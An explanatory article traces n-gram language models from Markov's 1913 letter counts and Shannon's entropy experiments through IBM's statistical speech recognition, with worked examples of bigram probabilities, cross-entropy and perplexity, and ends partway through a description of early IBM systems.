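# From Shannon's n-gram models to large language models: what carried over

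## What does an n-gram model compute?

An n-gram language model predicts the next word of a text from the few words just before it, using counts of how often each word followed the same few words in a large body of text. Andrei Markov made similar counts of vowels and consonants in 1913, and Claude Shannon applied the idea to English in 1948. From the 1970s, such models helped computers recognise speech and later translate. Neural networks have since taken over those jobs. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also learn by predicting what comes next in a text, which raises the question of how much of the older method they retain.

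A token is the unit a model predicts, which can be a letter, a word or a piece of a word. A corpus is the text used to estimate the model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "the cat" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "the cat sat" is a 3-gram, or trigram. Current systems mostly use pieces of words, because a few tens of thousands of pieces are enough to spell out any text, including typos (Hanada 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). In English a token is often a whole word, but text in other languages is split more finely. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2026), the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. The examples below use whole words to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

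In the technical sense, a language model is anything that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the earlier tokens, called the context. After "so long and thanks for", a decent model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. In everyday use, "language model" now means a chatbot, but the technical definition requires only next-token probabilities, so even a printed table of word counts qualifies.

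### From whole sentences to next words

A model that scores next words can also score whole sentences, thanks to a rule of probability called the chain rule. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For a text of k words:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

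The vertical bar means "given". For "the cat sat", the product is P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat). This identity holds for any text and requires no assumptions about language.

The later factors are hard to estimate because their contexts are long. Jurafsky and Martin ask how probable "blue" is after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". To estimate this by counting, we would find every occurrence of that string and calculate the share followed by "blue". Even the entire web is too small for this, because people keep writing new sentences.

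So n-gram models throw most of the context away. They rest on the Markov assumption, the simplification that only a fixed number of the latest words matters for the next one:

P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) ≈ P(wₖ | wₖ₋ₙ₊₁ … wₖ₋₁)

An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the last n−1 words. In the Walden Pond example, a bigram model uses P(blue | beautifully), and a trigram model uses P(blue | so beautifully). The assumption that earlier words don't matter is false, since the end of a sentence often depends on how it began. But it is useful in practice because short contexts recur often enough to count which words follow them.

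The estimate itself is a single division:

P(word | context) = count(context, word) / count(context)

An n-gram model can estimate the probability that a word follows a given context as the fraction of the context's occurrences in the corpus in which that word came next. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate because, of all the probabilities the model could use, these make the corpus most probable. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a million words, so its estimated probability regardless of context is 0.0004. That may be a poor estimate for another million words, but it is the value that makes 400 occurrences in this million most likely.

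### A corpus of nine words

A bigram model needs only the number of times each pair of adjacent words occurs in a corpus. The example corpus here has three sentences: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". The example counts pairs only within sentences and uses no start or end markers.

| Context | cat | dog | sat | ran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
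| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the model. P(cat | the) = 2/3 and P(dog | the) = 1/3. After "cat", the words "sat" and "ran" each have probability 1/2. After "dog", "sat" has probability 1, and P(ran | dog) = 0/1 = 0. But "the dog ran" is good English that the corpus happens not to contain.

Every sentence in this corpus opens with "the", so a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its other words. "The cat sat" gets 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, "the cat ran" gets the same, and "the dog sat" gets 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. These add up to 1, so the model reproduces its corpus exactly and can't produce any other sentence.

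(Working models do not ignore boundaries. They add an artificial marker at the start of each sentence, so that the first word has a context, and another at the end. Without the end marker, the probabilities of all two-word sentences would sum to 1, those of all three-word sentences would sum to 1 again, and so on, and the model would have no single distribution over sentences.)

Applied to real text, the same arithmetic gives probabilities that reflect grammar and facts about the world, though nobody wrote either into the model. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 sentences typical of what people asked the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a 1990s dialogue system that answered questions about places to eat. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" comes next 827 times, so P(want | i) is 0.33. After "want", the word "to" has a probability of 0.66, "chinese" 0.0065 and "english" 0.0011. The high probability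 of verbs after "to" reflects grammar, while the gap between "chinese" and "english" reflects how much more often people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food than for English food.

For the whole request "i want english food", with its start and end markers, the product is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, even though the sentence is ordinary. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, until a computer rounds it to zero. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

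### Surprisal, entropy, cross-entropy, perplexity

The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, in bits. A word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprisal, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one with probability 1 carries none. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the surprisals of the words in a sentence add up to the surprisal of the sentence. In the toy model, with "the" as given, "cat" has a surprisal of 0.585 bits and "sat" has 1 bit. The total is 1.585 bits for two words, or 0.79 bits per word.

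Entropy is the average surprisal when the probabilities are the true ones. It is also the smallest average number of bits per message that any code can achieve. Jurafsky and Martin explain this with a horse race, an example they borrow from a textbook on information theory. A gambler wants to tell a bookmaker which of eight horses to back. Numbering the horses in binary takes 3 bits per message. If the gambler picks the first horse half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, the fourth a sixteenth, and each of the other four one time in 64, a code can use fewer bits on average by giving likelier horses shorter messages. It sends "0" for the first horse, "10" for the second, and so on up to six digits for each of the last four. The average message is then 2 bits long, which equals the entropy, so no code can do better. If all eight horses were equally likely, the entropy would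 be 3 bits and the binary numbering would already be optimal.

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of a text under a model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose that in some body of text "the" is followed by "cat" two thirds of the time and by "dog" one third. The entropy of the next word is then 0.92 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 1.21 bits, because its surprisal is only 0.15 bits for "cat" but 3.32 bits for "dog". The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.92 bits, and only a model with probabilities of exactly 2/3 and 1/3 reaches it.

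That floor is what makes the measure useful for English, where nobody knows the true probabilities. Of two models, the one with the lower cross-entropy is closer to the truth, even if the truth itself stays out of reach. To measure it, one takes a long stretch of held-out text, meaning text kept apart from the corpus that supplied the counts, and averages the surprisal over its k words:

cross-entropy ≈ −(1/k) × log₂ P(w₁ … wₖ)

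The sign is "≈" because the exact definition assumes an infinitely long text from a source whose statistics do not change over time. Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge that natural language is not such a source.

Perplexity turns the bits back into a number of choices. It is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy or, equivalently, the probability of the text raised to the power −1/k. For "cat sat" after "the", the probability is 1/3, and the perplexity is 2 to the power 0.79, or √3 ≈ 1.73. On average, predicting those two words was as hard as picking from 1.73 equally likely options. A model that gives each of three colour words probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text made of those words. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue".

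On newspaper text the numbers are much larger. Jurafsky and Martin estimated three models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that ignores context and uses only how common each word is had a perplexity of 962, the bigram model 170, and the trigram model 109. These are equivalent to 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word, so the first word of context helped far more than the second. Such comparisons are fair only if the models have the same vocabulary and the test text is new to them, because a model whose counts already include the test sentences gets a misleadingly low perplexity.

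Developers of large language models still use the measure that speech researchers first applied to earlier models, but they usually take the natural logarithm, which gives an answer in nats instead of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) works through the sentence "I really like chocolate" by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. This average is called cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. In nats, the toy example scores 0.55 per word, and its perplexity is still 1.73. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent and proposes them as a common measure for AI developers.

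### Two limits

The model still assigns "The dog ran" a probability of zero. The surprisal of "ran" after "dog" is therefore infinite, which makes the average surprisal infinite. If a million-word test contains even one word pair that never appeared in training, the perplexity is infinite, however good the other predictions are.

Larger corpora also lack many possible word sequences. By Jurafsky and Martin's count, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different pairs. Even if no pair were repeated, the works could contain only about one in 950 of them. Most of the missing pairs are nonsense, but many are not. Adding more text helps only partly. In December 2023 Hanada, who teaches at Queen Mary University of London, searched Google for the exact words "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary" and found no match, although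 the sentence is true of tens of thousands of people. This problem is called data sparsity, and the usual remedy is smoothing, which moves a little probability from sequences the corpus contains to sequences it lacks.

The short window causes a different kind of failure. Hanada's example is "London is the biggest city in", where the next word should be "England" or something similar. A trigram model predicts the next word from "city in" alone, without "London", so it can continue with "India". Linguists and engineers use the term long-range dependence when one word influences another many words later.

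Fixing either problem tends to make the other worse. To include "London", the model must use the previous six words as context, which makes it a 7-gram model. But each added word multiplies the number of possible sequences by the vocabulary size while the corpus stays the same size, so more of the counts are zero. Hanada puts the realistic limit at n = 4 or 5.

### What a large language model is

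A large language model also computes probabilities for the next token, but it uses a neural network instead of a table of counts. Its context can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, compared with two for a trigram model. The network is a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network computes probabilities for the next token at each point in an enormous corpus, mostly web pages. An algorithm reduces the cross-entropy by adjusting the parameters so that the actual next token would get a little more probability, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. The pretrained model can continue any text, but it may not do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses,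 on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers. Raschka summarizes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and the later stages as giving it access to that knowledge.

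## How did Markov and Shannon turn text into a prediction problem?

Andrei Markov counted letters in a poem to win an argument about probability, not to predict text. He presented the result to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg on 23 January 1913. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) traces the argument to the law of large numbers, by which averages settle down as cases accumulate. For example, the share of heads gets closer to one half the more often someone tosses a fair coin. In 1902 the Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov used this law to defend free will. He assumed that it holds only for events that do not influence one another. Crime statistics obey the law, he reasoned, so the acts behind them must be independent and therefore free.

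Markov challenged the assumption in 1906 by studying a system with two states, in which the chance of the next state depends on the present one. He proved that the share of time spent in each state still settles at a fixed value, provided that all four transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Nekrasov had to withdraw his claim. Link points out in *Traces of the Mouth* that the proof was purely theoretical and that Markov's first real data came from Pushkin's novel in verse *Eugene Onegin*.

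### Vowels and consonants in Pushkin

Markov took the first 20,000 letters of the poem, leaving out spaces, punctuation and the silent hard and soft signs, and sorted them into 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. Among neighbouring pairs, he counted 1,104 in which a vowel followed a vowel and 3,827 in which a consonant followed a consonant. The other 15,000 or so pairs had one of each.

Hayes calculates that if each letter were independent of the one before, about 3,731 of the pairs would be double vowels, more than three times the 1,104 Markov counted. Dividing Markov's counts gives the transition probabilities, as in an n-gram model. A vowel follows a vowel with probability 1,104/8,638, or 0.128, and follows a consonant with probability 7,534/11,362, or 0.663. This is a bigram model with only two tokens, vowel and consonant. Hayes repeated the count on an English translation and found the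 same preference for alternation, with corresponding probabilities of 0.175 and 0.526.

The law of large numbers still holds for letters in a text because the dependence between them fades quickly. After a vowel, the chance of finding another vowel is 0.13 one letter later, 0.59 two letters later and 0.34 three letters later. Ten letters later, it is within about 0.001 of 0.43, the share of vowels in the whole sample. Markov used this by writing the text into tables ten letters wide and counting vowels down the columns as well as along the rows. Neighbouring letters in a column are ten places apart in the poem, so they are almost independent.

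Alternation also makes the vowel counts steadier. A block of 100 letters has about 43 vowels. If the letters were independent, the count would typically differ from that average by about 5. In Pushkin's text, a consonant is likely to follow a vowel, which offsets the surplus. In Markov's theory, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is multiplied by (1 + d)/(1 − d), where d is the probability of a vowel after a vowel minus that of a vowel after a consonant. Here d is 0.128 − 0.663 = −0.535, so the factor is 0.303, and the typical difference falls to 2.7. When Markov took the two preceding letters into account, he got a factor of 0.195. The vowel counts in the poem did vary much less than they would with independent letters, so the theory held in its first test on real data.

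Markov did all this with pencil and paper. Hayes tried circling double vowels by hand and missed 62 of 248, but Markov was more careful. In *Markov reads Puškin, again*, Sabatini (2026) recounted the same 76 stanzas by computer, in modern spelling, and got factors of 0.303 and 0.199, compared with Markov's 0.303 and 0.195.

Sabatini then analysed all 107,168 letters of the poem. A chain that chose between vowel and consonant based on the previous two letters generated sequences in which three-letter patterns were about as common as in Pushkin's text. This is a weak test, because the chain's probabilities come from those same patterns. More surprisingly, runs of three vowels or three consonants become more common as the Russian poem goes on, while an Italian translation shows no such drift. Sabatini suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the drift is linked to the plot. Because of such drift,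 one fixed table of probabilities may not fit even a single book.

### Text as the output of a random source

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, came to text from engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to know how much capacity a channel such as a telegraph line needs to carry a message. That depends on how likely each message is. Morse code already used this fact by giving E, the most common letter in English, a single dot and giving rare letters such as Q, X and Z longer signals. A message's meaning doesn't matter to the engineer, because the equipment has to work for every message someone might send.

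He therefore described the sender as a source that picks one symbol after another at random, with probabilities that may depend on the symbols already picked. Mathematicians call this a stochastic process. Both English and a made-up rule for stringing together five letters count as sources under this definition. The probabilities describe what a receiver can expect before the next symbol arrives, not how people choose what to write. Meaning matters only where it affects those probabilities.

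Shannon built a series of increasingly close imitations of English to show how well such a source can approximate it. The letter-based ones use 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space.

| How the source picks the next symbol | Beginning of the sample |
|---|---|
| All 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| Letters as frequent as in English | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| Letter depends on the previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE |
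| Letter depends on the previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS |
| Words as frequent as in English | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| Word depends on the previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

The third and fourth rows are bigram and trigram models of letters, and the last row is a bigram model of words. Shannon noticed that each sample reads reasonably well over about twice the range that its rule covers. The word bigram model chooses each word based only on the one before it, yet it produced "attack on an English writer that the character of this", ten words that could appear in a real sentence, although the sample as a whole has no coherent meaning.

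Shannon made most of the samples without a table of probabilities. For the letter-pair sample, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter from the page. He then turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. He looked for this new letter on another page, and so on. If h follows a third of the t's in the book, a search for a t will end at one followed by h about a third of the time, so the method picks h with roughly the right probability. For the trigram sample he searched for the last two letters, and for the final sample he searched for whole words.

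Shannon stopped at word pairs because, in his words, the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". To make each word depend on the previous two, he would have had to search for a particular word pair, such as "frontal attack", which may appear once or never in a whole book. This problem, data sparsity, limited n-gram models before anyone had run one on a computer.

This procedure, now called sampling, draws the next token at random according to its probability given the context, adds it to the text, and repeats with the new context. Large language models generate text the same way, using a neural network instead of the book.

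Computers make the counting easy, but the data are still sparse. Hayes ran letter models with several context lengths on the English translation of *Eugene Onegin*. The string "eau" occurs 27 times, 18 of them before a t (as in "beauty") and four before an x (as in "Bordeaux"), so after "eau" the program picks t with probability 18/27. The output was gibberish with one letter of context and mostly pronounceable with three, and with five nearly all the words were real. With seven, the program copied whole phrases from the poem. Some of the apparent progress is therefore copying, since most seven-letter strings are so rare in one book that the program often has only one continuation to choose from.

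Shannon had first assembled these samples for code-breaking. Three years before publishing them, he included the same series in a confidential memorandum, *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (Shannon, 1945). A code-breaker can solve a cipher because only a few of the possible decipherings look like English. Shannon estimated that about 30 intercepted letters are enough to identify the solution to a cipher that swaps each letter for another. He judged the word-pair source close enough to English for many code-breaking purposes, because code-breakers mostly rely on patterns of no more than two or three words.

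### Measuring the uncertainty of the next letter

The samples give only an impression of how much each step helps. In 1951, Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured it in bits. His N-gram entropy, F_N, is the average uncertainty about the next letter for someone who knows the N − 1 letters before it:

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) × log₂ p(j | b)

The sum runs over every block b of N − 1 letters and every letter j that can follow it. p(b, j) is the probability of the block followed by the letter, and p(j | b) is the probability of the letter given the block. F_N is thus the lowest cross-entropy that an N-gram model of letters can reach on English. Extra context can't make the next letter more uncertain on average, so F_N never rises as N grows. Its limit is the entropy of English.

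F_N is easier to calculate as the entropy of blocks of N letters minus the entropy of blocks of N − 1 letters. Shannon used published tables of how often letters and letter pairs occur to compute an entropy of 4.14 bits for single letters and 7.70 bits for pairs, so F₂ is 7.70 − 4.14 = 3.56 bits.

| Bits per letter | No statistics (F₀) | Letters (F₁) | Pairs (F₂) | Triples (F₃) | Word frequencies |
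|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 letters | 4.70 | 4.14 | 3.56 | 3.3 | 2.62 |
| 26 letters and space | 4.76 | 4.03 | 3.32 | 3.1 | 2.14 |

The first figure, 4.70, is the base-2 logarithm of 26. The figure for triples is less certain than those before it because Shannon's table left out triples that straddle two words, such as the WOW in "two words", so he had to estimate them with a rough correction.

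The published tables stopped at three-letter blocks. Compiling longer ones would have helped only up to a point, because the number of possible blocks rises from 456,976 for four letters to about 209 billion for eight. Nobody in 1951 could have estimated the frequencies of that many blocks by counting.

Shannon also used word frequencies to estimate the entropy of English. "The" makes up about 7.1% of English words and "of" about 3.4%, and the nth most common word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n. Shannon calculated that these probabilities add up to 1 at the 8,727th word, cut the list off there and got an entropy of 11.82 bits per word. At an average of 4.5 letters per word, that is 2.62 bits per letter. He considered this comparable to the value for blocks of five or six letters, because letters constrain each other more within a word than across a word boundary. He had miscalculated,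 and the sum reaches 1 only at about the 12,367th word. The entropy of that list is about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 bits per letter.

By extending the series to eight letters, Shannon had estimated about 2.3 bits per letter, roughly half of the 4.70 bits that random letters would carry. He called the missing half redundancy, the part of a text that the structure of the language determines. He also checked the 50% figure by deleting letters from a passage and asking someone to restore them. In a language without redundancy, he argued, any array of letters would be a valid crossword, while too much redundancy would make large crosswords impossible. By his analysis, they are just possible at 50%.

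### A reader in place of a table

Eight letters is little more than a word, and much of what makes English predictable spans phrases and sentences. No table could cover patterns that long, but people already know a lot about them. Anyone who speaks a language can finish a common phrase or spot a misprint, so Shannon used a human reader as the predictor.

In the first experiment, the reader guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After a right guess the reader moved on, and after a wrong one Shannon supplied the correct letter. The reader got 89 of 129 symbols right, or 69%, counting spaces as symbols. The mistakes fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. For "the room was not very light", a record that shows a dash for each right guess and the correct letter for each wrong one looks like this:

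`----ROO------NOT-V-----I---`

Shannon argued that the record loses none of the text, even though dashes replace most of the letters. An identical twin of the reader, who would make exactly the same guesses in the same situation, could use the record to recover the whole passage. The twin would guess each letter in turn, keeping the guess where the record has a dash and replacing it where the record has a letter. Either way, the twin would then know the text up to that point and could guess the next letter.

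Any fixed rule that gives a best guess for every context can replace the twin, as long as the sender and receiver both have it. The sender transmits only the record, and the receiver rebuilds the text. Since the record is mostly dashes, a code that uses fewer digits for likely symbols can make it much shorter than the original. A better predictor produces more dashes and therefore a shorter message. In this sense, prediction and compression are the same task, and neither directly uses the meaning of the text.

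A second version yields more information. The reader keeps guessing each letter until it is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a sentence of 102 symbols that begins "there is no reverse on a motorcycle", the reader got 79 symbols on the first guess, 8 on the second and only 8 after more than five guesses. The first r of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the v took 17, but the next three letters took one guess each. Such scores were typical of a good reader with ordinary literary prose, and Shannon found newspapers, scientific writing and poetry generally harder to predict.

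For the main experiment, Shannon chose 100 random extracts of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The reader guessed the letters of each extract in order, which gave Shannon 100 results for each amount of context from 0 to 14 letters. He replaced the results for 0 and 1 letters with more reliable values calculated from frequency tables. The reader could consult frequency tables for letters, pairs and triples, a list of common words and a dictionary. In a separate test, the reader knew the previous 100 letters.

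The reader also guessed two extracts of 101 letters backwards, from the last letter to the first. This felt much harder, but the first guess was right 66 times, compared with 70 going forwards. The theory predicts that the two directions are equally uncertain, because F_N is the entropy of long blocks minus that of slightly shorter ones, and a block has the same entropy whichever end one starts from.

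### From guesses to bits

Counts of guesses are not yet bits. Let q₁ be the share of letters that the reader gets at the first guess, q₂ the share at the second, and so on. For a predictor that always guesses letters in order of probability, Shannon proved that the entropy lies between two numbers that depend only on these shares:

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

The twin argument gives the upper bound. The text and the list of guess numbers determine each other, so they carry the same information. If the numbers occur with frequencies q₁, q₂ and so on, the list carries at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ bits per number, and it reaches that maximum only if each number is independent of those before it.

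To derive the lower bound, we can list the probabilities of the possible next letters in one context in descending order, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Choosing a letter in two stages gives exactly these probabilities. The first stage picks a number i with probability i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁), and the second picks one of the i most likely letters with equal chances. Once i is known, the uncertainty about the letter is log₂ i bits. Knowing i can't increase the uncertainty on average, so the entropy in this context is at least Σ i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i. Averaging over all contexts replaces each pᵢ with qᵢ and gives Shannon's lower bound.

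Suppose a reader guesses 80% of letters on the first try, 10% on the second and 10% on the third, so q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In the lower bound, the i = 1 term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0, and the i = 2 term is zero because q₂ = q₃. The remaining term is 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits. The upper bound is 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.92 bits.

Both extremes are possible. In one language, the next letter might be certain 70% of the time and one of three equally likely letters the other 30%. The first guess is then right 80% of the time (70% + 10%) and the second and third 10% each, so q is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the entropy is 0.48 bits. In another language, every context might have one letter with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.1 each. Here q is the same, but the entropy is 0.92 bits.

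For printed English, Shannon got these results:

| Letters known | Right at first guess | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

When the previous 100 letters are known, the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon summarised this as about one bit, which raises the estimated redundancy from 50% to roughly 75%. At about 5.5 symbols per word, counting the space, the range equals 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word. Jurafsky and Martin's trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal*, at 6.8 bits per word, is near the upper end, but the comparison is loose because the texts and vocabularies differ.

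The range is wide, and its bounds are uncertain because most rows are based on only 100 samples and Shannon smoothed the rarer counts before calculating. He proved that neither bound can rise as the context grows, yet both are higher with 14 letters of context than with 7, which can only be sampling error. With two letters known, the upper bound was 3.0 bits, slightly below the 3.1 bits he had calculated from tables for the same amount of context.

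The samples also came from one book, a biography in good prose, which is easier to guess than a newspaper. The estimate of one bit per letter therefore describes that kind of English more than English in general. Shannon expected the figures to become more erratic, and to depend more on the type of text, as the context grew longer.

The proof of the lower bound also assumes a perfect predictor. Human readers sometimes try a less likely letter first, which spreads out the guess counts and raises the calculated lower bound, possibly above the true entropy. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the slack in the bound more than made up for this, and he was "reasonably confident" of both bounds apart from sampling error. The upper bound of 1.3 is more reliable than the lower bound of 0.6 because it holds for any consistent predictor, even a bad one.

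Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect reader and unlimited samples, because guesses show only the order of the likely letters. The two imaginary languages above lead to the same first, second and third guesses, even though their letter probabilities differ. A model that assigns a probability to every letter gives a single number, its cross-entropy, which on average is at least as high as the true entropy. For this reason, later researchers who returned to Shannon's question replaced the reader with computer models.

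## Why did speech recognition and translation adopt n-gram models?

For about twenty years after Shannon's guessing experiments, most people who studied language with computers ignored word statistics. In 1956 Shannon called information theory a "scientific bandwagon" and warned that its popularity could collapse overnight once people noticed that words like entropy and redundancy do not solve every problem. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who later revived the statistical approach, describes the collapse. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the field turned to formal grammars. Artificial intelligence researchers, meanwhile, treated everything from perception to conversation as a kind of theorem proving. In the late 1970s Ken Church, then a student at MIT, quoted one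 of his professors, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake," when Liberman suggested that he attach probabilities to the rules of his grammar.

Funding also dried up, largely because of John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way", and that nobody learns anything from it.

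Pierce also argued on technical grounds that a machine could not type out general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. The letter's abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), quotes the psychologist William James: "much of what we think we hear is supplied from our memory". Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, retells Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they constantly guess what the other person is saying. According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for several years. Most other American groups kept to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from a short list, or left the field.

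If listeners rely on guessing which words are likely, a machine needs a way to guess too. The researchers who revived the field in the 1970s estimated how likely words were by counting them.

### Recognition as decoding

IBM took up speech recognition because it feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for every purpose, which would end demand for better ones, and someone suggested that recognising speech would use a lot of computing. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls arriving in 1972 for a summer job and ending up leading the group. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written dissertations on information theory, so they treated speech as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words W in mind. The voice, microphone and signal processing turn it into a sound record A, and the recogniser has to work back from A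 to W.

The best guess is the word string with the highest probability given the sound, P(W | A). Counting can't supply this probability, because no two recordings are exactly alike. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same whichever string the recogniser considers, so P(A) is the same for every candidate and can't affect which one wins. That leaves

Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

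The first factor is the probability that someone who says W will produce this sound. The second is the probability that someone says W. Jelinek's group named them the acoustic model and the language model, terms the field now uses.

The split is practical because the two factors need different data. Researchers need recordings of people reading known sentences to estimate the acoustic model. The language model requires only text, which is much cheaper, and it can be any model that scores word strings.

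For the acoustic model, IBM's system converted each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols, so a three-second sentence became a string of 300 symbols. Each word had its own hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states the observer can't see. The states represented stages in pronouncing the word, and each step produced a sound symbol with a certain probability.

Suppose a speaker says "they walked down the aisle" and a cough blurs the last word. The candidates for that word are "aisle", "isle" and "mile". "Aisle" and "isle" sound identical, and the cough makes the sound fit "mile" three times better than either. All three candidates share the first four words, so the probabilities of those words cancel out. The example again leaves out the end marker. The numbers are invented, and the language model probabilities in the table are per million.

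| Last word | Acoustic model | Bigram: after "the" | Product | Trigram: after "down the" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aisle | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 80 |
| isle | 0.02 | 60 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| mile | 0.06 | 100 | 6 | 50 | 3 |

The acoustic model alone would rank "mile" first and could never separate "aisle" from "isle". The bigram model puts the right answer, "aisle", at a further disadvantage, since "the isle" is common in a corpus that often mentions the Isle of Wight. With one more word of context, "aisle" scores 27 times higher than the next candidate. If these were the only candidates, dividing each trigram product by their sum, 83.2, would give "aisle" a probability of 96%. The formula leaves out this division by P(A), which doesn't change the order of the candidates.

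A real recogniser can't list its candidates like this, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ ten-word strings. An n-gram model makes the search easier because its predictions depend only on the last few words. Suppose two partial transcriptions have reached the same point in the recording and end in the same two words. A trigram model gives every continuation the same probability after either of them, so the less probable transcription can never overtake the other, and the recogniser can drop it. IBM used a version of this procedure, called the Viterbi algorithm, although Jelinek admits that it does not always find the best string. The shortcut would not work with a language model that used the whole sentence.

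James Baker independently reached a similar design as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. The US defence research agency ARPA had begun a speech understanding programme in 1971, and a study group chaired by Allen Newell had advised researchers to combine six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. One Carnegie Mellon system, Hearsay, had a separate module for each kind of knowledge, and the modules worked together. Baker's system, Dragon, represented every level as a hidden Markov process and nested the levels to form a single, very large Markov process.

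Modelling language as a Markov chain was controversial, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). Linguists knew that even far richer grammars fail to capture a natural language. Supporters replied that the model is an approximation and makes no assumption about what language is. If some fact about the past matters for the future, the designer can build it into the state. In a trigram model, the state includes only the last two words. Jelinek considered Dragon, the Bakers' recogniser, clearly the best of the ARPA programme, and IBM hired both Bakers before they had their doctorates.

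### What the early systems could do

IBM began with sentences that a small artificial grammar generated at random, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Since the researchers had written the grammar, they knew the exact probability P(W) of each sentence W. The grammar's perplexity was about 7.

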